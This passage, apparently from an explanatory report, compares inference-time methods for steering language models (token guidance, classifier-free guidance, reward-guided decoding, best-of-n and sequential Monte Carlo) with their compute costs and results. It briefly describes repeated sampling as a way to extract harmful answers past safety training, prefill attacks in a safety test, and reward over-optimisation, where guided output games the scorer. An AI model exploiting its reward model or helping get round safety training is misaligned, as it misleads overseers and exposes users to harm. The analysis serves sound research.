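One of the first methods, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM, 2019), uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activations whether the text has the desired attribute. The gradient of that estimate shows how to change the activations to raise it. PPLM shifts the stored activations slightly in that direction and runs the model again to get new next-token probabilities. Each token needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about as much arithmetic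 as two forward passes. This makes k = 4 for a model of any size, because the extra passes run through the model itself.

Methods from 2020 and 2021 moved the extra work to separate networks, which can be smaller. FUDGE uses a classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by that estimate. This is the same correction as for masks, except that the text must be, say, polite instead of valid. GeDi runs a small language model twice, once with a label for the desired attribute and once with the opposite label, and uses Bayes' rule to classify every possible next token. DExperts runs two fine-tuned models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text, and favours tokens that are more probable under the expert than under the anti-expert.

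Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, counted the operations several of these methods need and compared how the methods affect toxic text. Their method, RAD, uses a small reward model to score each of the 20 most likely next tokens, then adds that score, multiplied by a strength β, to the token's logit. In the toxicity test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which an automatic scorer rated at least one continuation toxic.

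| Method | k on GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 3.4 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| Quark (fine-tuning) | 1 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

PPLM quadrupled the compute and barely changed the toxic rate. RAD almost eliminated toxic output and kept the text fluent. But Quark, which changes the weights once, came close to RAD with no extra compute per request. (Its toxic rate comes from an earlier version of the scorer, so that comparison is approximate.)

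The overhead almost disappears when the same small guide models steer a much larger model. On LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, Deng and Raffel put k at 1.03 for RAD and 1.01 for GeDi, while PPLM stayed at 4. But RAD controlled the larger model less well. At the same steering strength, it lowered LLaMA's toxic rate from 21.5% to 10.8%, a much smaller cut than on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that LLaMA and the GPT-2 reward model split text into different tokens, which distorts the reward model's scores.

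All these results come from base models. Ashok and Póczos found that, on an instruction-tuned model, a simple prompt controlled style better than FUDGE or DExperts. Token-level guidance remains useful only if combining it with a prompt gives better control than the prompt alone.

### Running the model with and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt itself. The technique comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. Write c for the prompt and w for the text that follows. One way to make the text fit the prompt better is to weight each text by how strongly it points back to that prompt, raised to a power γ:

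p̂(w | c) ∝ p(w) · p(c | w)^γ

Computing p(c | w) would seem to require a classifier. But by Bayes' rule it equals p(w | c) · p(c) / p(w), and p(c) is the same for every w, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This leaves

p̂(w | c) ∝ p(w) · (p(w | c) / p(w))^γ

Both quantities come from the same language model, which runs once with the prompt and once without it. The decoder applies the formula one token at a time. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is ordinary prompting, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

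For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and γ = 2:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability without it | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2/3 |
| Weight | 0.25 · 2² = 1 | 0.75 · (2/3)² = 1/3 |
| New probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the prompt alone, the two tokens are equally likely. But the prompt has doubled the probability of A, and guidance amplifies that change. With γ = 3, the probability of A would rise to 0.9.

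The second run can also be given a prompt for the output to move away from, instead of no prompt. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on GPT4All, an early open chatbot that often ignored its system prompt. The first run had an instruction such as "write a sad response", and the second had the chatbot's default instruction, "write an appropriate response". In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better 75% of the time at γ = 3. At that setting, the guided answers were still as relevant to the user's question as the unguided ones, but relevance fell from γ = 4 upwards.

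On two sets of mathematics problems, mild guidance also raised the share of reasoning chains that ended in an answer a program could read, and accuracy rose with it. Under strong guidance, the answers stayed readable but more of them were wrong. This is the same gap between passing a check and answering well that Yoon and colleagues found in training.

The second run roughly doubles the compute when prompts are short. It adds less when prompts are long, because it doesn't process the prompt. In Epoch AI's case, generating the output takes a third of the arithmetic, so a second run without the prompt would make k about 1.3. The saving disappears if the second run needs its own version of a long prompt. Both runs use the same weights, so guidance needs no memory for another network, and they can go in parallel, so it needn't double the delay.

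### Guidance against a model of twice the size

A developer willing to double the compute could instead run a model with twice as many parameters and prompt it normally. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options on nine benchmarks, using 15 base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against operations per token and fitted one curve to the plain models and another to the guided ones. Guidance doubles the operations per token, so a guided model appears next to a plain model twice its size. They tested whether the two curves differed, using a significance threshold of 0.01.

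Guidance won on two benchmarks, the plain models won on two, and the other five showed no significant difference. The table gives the p-value for each (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two curves were really the same). It also sets two guided models, both at γ = 1.5, beside plain models of about twice their size:

| Benchmark | Result of the test | Pythia 1.4B guided | Pythia 2.8B plain | LLaMA 30B guided | LLaMA 65B plain |
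|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | guidance (p < 0.001) | 72.7 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 79.1 |
| SciQ | guidance (0.008) | 85.1 | 83.3 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| WinoGrande | plain (0.003) | 56.0 | 60.1 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA | plain (0.008) | 15.9 | 22.1 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| HellaSwag | no difference (0.012) | 54.3 | 59.3 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| PIQA | no difference (0.030) | 72.5 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | no difference (0.216) | 29.6 | 33.1 | 57.4 | 55.6 |
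| BoolQ | no difference (0.345) | 63.8 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| ARC-Easy | no difference (0.355) | 59.6 | 58.8 | 83.2 | 79.7 |

The conference version, *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2024), describes the gains in its abstract as "equivalent to a model with twice the parameter-count". The test supports a weaker claim, because with so few models on each curve it could easily miss a real gap. At the more common threshold of 0.05, only three of the nine benchmarks would count as ties. The curves also use the best γ for each guided model, which favours guidance. In the direct comparisons above, the larger Pythia model wins on six of nine benchmarks, while guided LLaMA 30B wins on five and ties on one.

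The pattern makes some sense, because LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the passage contains most of the evidence. TriviaQA questions require facts that the prompt doesn't contain, so strengthening the prompt's influence can't supply them. Guidance lowered the TriviaQA scores of all four LLaMA models. The larger model is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs more knowledge. Guidance is a reasonable alternative when a model drifts from its prompt, especially if memory is limited, because the smaller model's weights take up half the space.

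Running costs can also differ when the number of operations is the same. On a lightly loaded machine, the two runs needed for guidance share one reading of the weights, whereas a model of twice the size has twice as many weights to read. This advantage disappears on a full machine. The larger model needs no tuning of γ and does better on tasks where guidance lowers accuracy. All nine benchmarks measure accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which option controls tone or format better. Instruction-tuned models may also behave differently from these base models.

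### Reward models and unfinished answers

A reward model can represent goals that are hard to put into a prompt, such as a pattern in people's preferences. But the decoder chooses each token before the rest of the answer exists, so it needs the expected final reward, which is V in Mudgal and colleagues' token-by-token formula.

As a shortcut, ARGS (2024) scores the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. Suppose someone asks how to deal with people who disagree with them, and one candidate for the first word is "Ignore". If 80% of the answers that start this way give good advice, such as ignoring insults, and get a reward of 1, while the rest are rude and get 0, the word's expected reward is 0.8. ARGS instead scores "Ignore" as though it were the whole reply. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the decoder also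 adds the marker that ends a text. Developers train reward models on pairs of complete answers, so the training doesn't determine what score a fragment should get.

Several methods get around this. Transfer-Q generates a continuation for every candidate and scores it, which is slow. RAD trains its reward model on unfinished texts, each labelled with the full text's rating. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) trains a value network to predict the expected final reward.

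Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, give the reward model the form of a language model. Its reward for an answer is a sum with one term per token:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here π_r is a learned distribution over next tokens. Training uses ordinary preference pairs to push the sum for the preferred answer above the sum for the rejected one. The decoder then samples in proportion to p(token) · π_r(token)^(1/β). Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can steer a model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could.

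This form also solves a problem of speed. An ordinary reward model produces one number per text, so comparing 20 candidates takes 20 runs. If each run also has to reread the answer so far, a 100-token answer means processing about 101,000 tokens (20 for the first step, 40 for the second, and so on up to 2,000). Storing the earlier results, as RAD does, reduces this to 2,000. GenARM needs only 100, because a single pass scores the whole vocabulary. The table applies the formula for k to each method, assuming 20 candidates and a value network that scores all of them at once:

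| Method | Extra work per token | k, guide as large as the model | k, guide a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | one forward and one backward pass of the model | 4 | 4 |
| Classifier-free guidance | one pass of the model | 2 | 2 |
| GeDi, DExperts | two passes of a guide | 3 | 1.2 |
| FUDGE, RAD, ARGS | one pass of a guide per candidate | 21 | 3 |
| Controlled decoding, GenARM | one pass of a guide | 2 | 1.1 |

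Measured times don't follow these counts exactly, because a machine with spare capacity can score candidates in parallel. Xu and colleagues timed 128-token answers on one graphics card, with a model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each. GenARM took 7.3 seconds, ARGS 7.7 and Transfer-Q 131. Wang and colleagues report that ARGS averaged 14.05 seconds per prompt. If those answers were also about 128 tokens long, ARGS produced about 9 tokens a second, far below Epoch AI's minimum of 35. In a separate measurement on 50 prompts, ARGS took 29.5 seconds with 10 candidates and 54.7 with 20, and the average reward didn't improve.

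The better signal produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4. On 300 requests, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers 65% of the time and those of ARGS 26% of the time. Against the same model fine-tuned with DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, while ARGS won only 24%. Doubling the compute of every request therefore matched what one round of fine-tuning achieves at k = 1.

GenARM does offer more flexibility. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, a developer can change the balance between them for each request. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning that retrains the model for every balance. Each added goal requires another pass per token, so two reward models as large as the language model would make k = 3.

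### What newer tests found

Tests from 2026 confirm that reward guidance can raise the reward, but the results varied by method and model. Wang and colleagues applied ARGS and controlled decoding to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. On a standard set of requests, the average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.23 with ARGS and to 3.09 with controlled decoding. On Llama 3 8B, ARGS again raised the reward, but controlled decoding gave no meaningful gain, even after the researchers doubled its training data and tried a second reward model. They suggest that the value network didn't generalize from its training prompts to new ones.

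Their own contribution is to change the reward before using it. In the earlier example of a curt and a polite reply, with β = 1, increasing the reward difference from 1 to 3 would raise the polite reply's probability from 23% to 69%. Their method therefore exaggerates the difference between good and bad answers, around a threshold that depends on the prompt, but keeps every reward within a fixed bound. This raised the average reward on Qwen3-8B to 3.33 with ARGS and 3.23 with controlled decoding, and required almost no extra compute.

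Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found that controlled decoding did better than ARGS, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' ranking. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues measured success with the same reward model that steered the output, whereas Chittepu and colleagues used separate models and GPT-4o mini as judges. A method that exploits errors in its reward model would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

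Their method, LARA, sets the balance between helpfulness and safety. It uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and steers with the combined score

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

Developers usually choose a weight like λ by trial and error. LARA sets a limit on average harm and searches for the smallest λ that stays within it. Average harm can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds this value, using 2,000 sample prompts with 20 answers each. The guarantee that harm stays within the limit applies when choosing among complete answers. For token-level methods, the λ found this way is only a sensible guess, because the exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation.

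In a comparison on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, separate reward models scored the answers from every token-level method as less helpful than the unguided model's, but also less harmful. Choosing the best of 20 complete answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any inference-time method. Fine-tuning with an explicit safety limit did better still, at k = 1. Controlled decoding scored better with GPT-4o mini as the judge than with the reward models, but still below the fine-tuned models.

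*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports much better results from intervening at only some tokens. Its method, GGRO, tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. When entropy passes a threshold, GGRO uses the gradient of a reward model to pick a token that should raise the reward, inserts it, and lets the language model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. At the threshold the paper recommends for safety, inserted tokens make up about 10% of the text.

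GGRO was tested on Llama 3.1 8B. In the safety test, an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | not given |
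| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best of 64 answers | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO scores best in three of the four quality columns and is the fastest of the control methods shown. Its lead was smaller on a 3-billion-parameter model paired with a weaker reward model, where the attack rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

Lin and Zhang also ran GGRO without the gradient, so that the model sampled several versions of each segment and kept the best. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was still 52.9%, so most of that gain came from generating alternatives and choosing among them. The gradient mattered more for safety. Without it, the attack rate was 38% instead of 26%. One possible reason is that the model rarely produces a refusal by itself after a harmful opening, so there is often no refusal among the samples to choose.

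The GGRO paper describes the overhead as minimal, but its timings compare GGRO only with other control methods, not with the plain model. For replies of at most 150 tokens, GGRO took 252 minutes per 100 requests, or about two and a half minutes each. ARGS took 212 minutes and choosing the best of 64 answers took 201, so all three would be too slow for live chat.

### What more compute doesn't fix

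Strong guidance makes text worse, and extra compute doesn't prevent this. One reason is that rare tokens can get too large a boost. Classifier-free guidance divides a token's probability with the prompt by its probability without it, raises that ratio to the power γ − 1, and multiplies the token's ordinary probability by the result. Suppose a stray token has a probability of 0.1% with the prompt and 0.001% without it, a ratio of 100. Its probability rises to about 9% with γ = 2 and about 91% with γ = 3.

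The experiments show the same trade-off. On LLaMA 65B, RAD at a strength of 100 lowered the toxic rate from 21.5% to 8.1% and raised perplexity only from 10.4 to 12.3. At 500, the toxic rate fell to 1.9%, but perplexity rose to 28.6 and the text became noticeably more repetitive. Using more compute to score more candidates made the text less fluent. On GPT-2 Large, at a strength of 100, going from 20 to 50 candidates lowered the toxic rate only from 0.5% to 0.4% but raised perplexity from 13.7 to 19.0, because the additional candidates were less likely words.

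Guidance also reduces the variety of a model's answers. Sanchez and colleagues gave a small coding model 100 attempts at each of 164 programming tasks. Guidance at γ = 1.1 raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. At γ = 2, both rates were well below the unguided figures. A developer who generates many answers and picks one may therefore gain less from selection when using guidance.

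A strongly guided model can also produce bad text that the reward model scores highly. When Wang and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the guided answer as good as or better than the unguided one less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at a low value prevented this but also lowered the reward. A more accurate reward model might allow stronger guidance, but running the same one more often would not.

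The other obstacle is access, because guidance has to change the probabilities before the decoder picks a token, and many commercial interfaces return only the finished text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Those few probabilities could in principle be enough for a method like RAD, which needs only the likeliest candidates, but the customer would have to send a new request for every token, or 1,000 requests for a 1,000-token answer. Classifier-free guidance needs each token's probability from both runs, and a token among the top few in one run may be missing from the other list. GGRO needs the full distribution to calculate entropy. Providers can use all of these methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually can't, no matter how much compute they are willing to pay for.

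## What does generating many answers and choosing one buy?

Customers of a closed model usually can't change its next-token probabilities, but they can send it the same request several times and keep the best reply. Best-of-n sampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw n answers to the same prompt, independently of one another.
2. Score each answer with a checker, a reward model or another language model.
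3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The method needs no extra training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it also works on models that developers have already trained on people's preferences. Compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of answers generated. How much control the method gives depends on whether a program can check the requirement.

### Checkable requirements

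Suppose each answer passes the check with probability p. All n answers fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To succeed 99% of the time, n has to be at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance that one answer passes | Answers needed for 99% success | Average number if one stops at the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 3.3 |
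| 0.1 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 100 |

The last column is for a variant that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). It draws one answer at a time and stops at the first that passes, which takes 1/p draws on average. At p = 0.3, it uses on average a quarter of the compute that 13 parallel answers use. It is slower, because the draws run one after another and about one request in 70 needs 13 or more.

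Redrawing also avoids the distortion that token masks cause. In the earlier example of a status field, redrawing until the output is valid gives `failed` 90% of the time and `complete` 10%, the right proportions. But it takes ten draws on average, because the model writes the invalid `cancelled` 90% of the time.

The formula overestimates the success rate when p varies between prompts and only its average is used. Suppose p is 0.59 for half of all prompts and 0.01 for the other half. A developer who measures only the average pass rate, 0.3, would expect 13 draws to succeed on 99% of prompts. They would succeed on only 56%, because 13 draws almost always succeed on the easy half but succeed just 12% of the time on the hard half.

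A pass also says nothing about quality. Redrawing would have accepted DeepSeek V4 Pro's empty five-number answer at once.

The same arithmetic helps attackers. If a model complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time, someone who sends the request 459 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n can be effective at getting past a model's safety training when the scorer favors harmful answers.

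### Why soft control grows so slowly

For soft goals such as tone, there is usually no pass mark, only a score to raise. Beirami and colleagues prove two limits:

KL(best-of-n ‖ original) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

win rate ≤ n / (n + 1)

The win rate is how often the scorer rates the best-of-n answer above a single plain answer. The limit comes from comparing n + 1 sampled answers, of which n go to best-of-n and one is the plain answer. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so the plain answer wins one time in n + 1.

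The table gives both limits, with the divergence in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The last column shows how far the top score is above the average, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| n | KL limit (nats) | Win rate limit | Top score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.3 |
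| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 2.8 |

Each row takes four times the compute of the one before, but the top score rises by less each time because best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already writes. An answer the model gives with probability q turns up among n draws with probability at most nq, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. A divergence of 10 nats, above which Mudgal and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, would take about 60,000 answers.

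Token-level guidance doesn't have this limit. A developer can increase its strength without extra compute and push the output as far from the original model as they like, although the text gets worse. Best-of-n is much less likely to produce broken text, because the model wrote every candidate by ordinary sampling.

The KL limit is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers treated it as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that has only two outputs, each with probability one half. The model's divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the limit keeps growing with the number of draws. The limit is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long free text. It is much too high when the model is likely to repeat an answer, as when asked for the capital of France.

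In their examples, best-of-n also achieves close to the highest win rate possible for a given divergence. Rewind-and-repeat wins more often for the same average compute but moves further from the original model. If it stops at the first answer in the top sixteenth of scores, it takes 16 draws on average and wins 97% of comparisons at a divergence of 2.77 nats, while best-of-16 wins 94% at 1.84 nats. The developer would have to know what score marks the top sixteenth for each prompt.

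### When the scorer is wrong

So far, the same scorer has both chosen the answers and measured their quality. In practice the scorer is a learned approximation of what people want, so picking the highest-scoring of many answers also favours answers that it rates too highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this on GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and chose among answers with those. For best-of-n, the true score followed

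R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. This shape was fitted on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed with up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

The curve rises to a peak at d = α / (2β) and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 answers:

| n | True score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
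| 16 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers, and choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers and more training data raised the true score. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

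Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the allowed divergence, the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human raters, scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

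For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n, so both quantities in the formula are logarithms. Once ln n passes the limit set by the data, drawing more answers is useless or harmful. The upper and lower bounds imply that raising the useful number of answers tenfold takes between ten and a hundred times as many comparisons. A developer who has reached the limit should therefore improve the scorer before generating more answers.

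### Is there a better way to choose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked whether a different selection rule could avoid over-optimisation. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on answers from the original model. Let C measure how much more often an ideal system would give its answers than the original model does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal system's true reward by at most about

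C / n + ε · √n

The first term is the risk that no good answer turns up, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of choosing an answer that the scorer overrates, and it grows with n because selection can make a misjudged answer up to n times as likely. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.31 at n = 40, 0.19 at n = 160 and 0.50 at n = 2,500.

Even with the best n, best-of-n can do worse than the theoretical optimum, because n has two jobs. A larger n is needed to find good answers, but a smaller n is the only protection against the scorer's errors. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these jobs. It gives each answer y a weight of

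max(0, (score of y − λ) / β)

and sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the drawn answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, and β limits how much likelier any answer can become, however many the developer draws.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using 8,192 answers per question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where success can be measured by checking against the correct answer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the plain model.

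| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The cautious rule prevented the loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two strongest. Changing the scorer mattered much more than changing the rule. The comparison favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192, far more than most developers would choose.

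Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the theoretical case against best-of-n. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) They object to measuring success by average true reward, because developers train most scorers on comparisons, which show which of two answers is better but not by how much. Doubling every score would change the error ε but not which answer best-of-n chooses. They instead measure success by win rate, and the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

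The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare answers that have a large effect on average reward but hardly affect win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally. Win rate is a reasonable measure for writing style. Average reward seems more relevant for a customer-service bot that could abuse a customer, because the size of the failure matters.

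Too large an n still causes over-optimisation under Sriraman and Block's measure. They propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, the pick is from the best 63. No answer can then become much more than 16 times as likely as it was in a single draw, even if N goes to a million. This method is far simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, and its guarantee never gets worse as N grows. But the developer still has to choose M, which is much the same problem as choosing n. The extra answers also help very little, since the part of the shortfall that depends on N is only about 1/N. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n can be tuned.

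### How many answers before accuracy falls?

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues showed in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (October 2026) that newer models are affected too. They stored 512 answers from each of three models to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and measured accuracy for n up to 256. With OASST-RM-2.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one answer to the best of 256.

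| Model | OASST scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | about +16 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | about +3 |

The newer Skywork scorer has 1.7 billion parameters, so it takes only slightly more compute than OASST. Replacing OASST with Skywork turned two losses into gains. OASST still helped the weakest model but harmed the strongest, and with it Qwen3.5 4B did best when it generated only one answer. A scorer that was good enough for last year's model may therefore make its successor's answers worse, at up to 256 times the compute.

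A developer can't detect this from the score, so they need some true results to choose n. Schweisthal and colleagues developed a way to estimate accuracy at each n from a log with one graded answer per prompt, plus a pool of ungraded answers. Their cautious version increases n only when the data show an improvement with high confidence. For Qwen3.5 4B with the OASST scorer, picking the n with the highest estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of trials, while the cautious version did so in 14%. Estimates for large n are unreliable because best-of-n then returns answers that rarely appear in the log. At n = 256, a log of 3,973 prompts provided about as much information as 25 prompts.

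### Spending compute on promising partial answers

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that went wrong in the first sentence. Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise version instead generates n versions of the next few tokens, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with n about a tenth as large. But keeping only one version at each step is risky, because a good opening can still lead to a poor answer.

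Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial answers alive, which it calls particles. It repeats three steps until the answers are finished:

1. **Extend.** The model adds a token, or a longer block, to each particle.
2. **Weight.** Each particle's weight is multiplied by a factor that measures how much better or worse the new text makes its prospects.
3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles from the old set, in proportion to the weights. Promising particles get copied, poor ones tend to disappear, and all weights return to being equal.

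At the end, the program returns one finished particle, chosen in proportion to its weight.

The method can be combined with a token mask. The weighting factor is then the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens before the mask removed the rest. A low value means the mask forced the model to choose among tokens it had given little probability.

The status field shows how this corrects the mask's distortion. With 100 particles, about 91 start with "c" and 9 with "f", both of which the mask permits. After "c", the model puts most of its probability on `cancelled` and only 1.1% on the path that leads to `complete`, so those 91 particles get a weight of 0.011 each, for a total of about 1. After "f", the model would write `failed` anyway, so those 9 particles keep a weight of 1 each, for a total of 9. Resampling then gives `failed` 90% of the time, as it should.

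With only ten particles, there is a 39% chance that all of them start with "c", and resampling can't introduce an option that no particle has tried.

The savings are largest when a long answer has to pass many small tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, regardless of the earlier parts. Only about one complete answer in 1,000 is right, so best-of-n needs about 4,700 answers for a 99% chance of success. With 16 particles and resampling after each part, the method fails only if all 16 get the same part wrong. The chance of this happening in any of the ten parts is about 0.015%, and the method uses as much compute as generating 16 answers.

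This example assumes that a program can test each part as soon as the model finishes it. If errors show up only at the end, resampling has no advantage over best-of-n. For soft goals, the weights have to come from a reward model that scores unfinished text, which brings the same weaknesses as token-level guidance. Because of repeated copying, the final answers may also all share one opening, so they vary less than independent draws.

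*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to four tasks: writing Python code for data science, turning questions into database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. It combines grammar masks with slower checks on meaning, such as running unfinished code. Small open models controlled this way outperformed models more than eight times their size. The small models need much less memory for their weights, but this result alone doesn't show that they save arithmetic, because running eight particles of a small model takes about as many operations per token as running a model eight times as large.

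The checks can be slow. An ordinary mask tests every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. That is practical for a grammar but not for a check that runs code. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin et al., 2025) describes a method that avoids most of this work by drawing a token from the model and testing only that one. If the token fails, the method rules it out and draws again from the rest. When permitted tokens hold 90% of the probability, this takes at most about 1.1 tests per generated token on average.

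Sequential Monte Carlo uses the total probability of the permitted tokens as its weight, but skipping the full mask leaves that total unknown. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it with a small amount of extra sampling, and the estimate is right on average. On database queries, molecules, goal inference, pattern matching and JSON, their method was faster and more accurate than the constrained decoding methods they compared it with. It saves more time with better models, because their first choice of token is more often permitted.

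## Does longer reasoning make a model follow instructions better?

Two studies from 2025 found that longer reasoning made models worse at following instructions. One would expect it to help, since a model that writes out its working before it answers could plan around a list of requirements and check a draft against the list. To use longer reasoning, the customer only has to pick a setting. It doesn't require a scorer, as choosing among many answers does, or access to the model's probabilities, as token-level guidance does.

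### How a model spends compute on reasoning

Reasoning tokens are ordinary tokens that a model generates to work through a problem before giving its final answer. Developers train models to use them mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when the answer is right.

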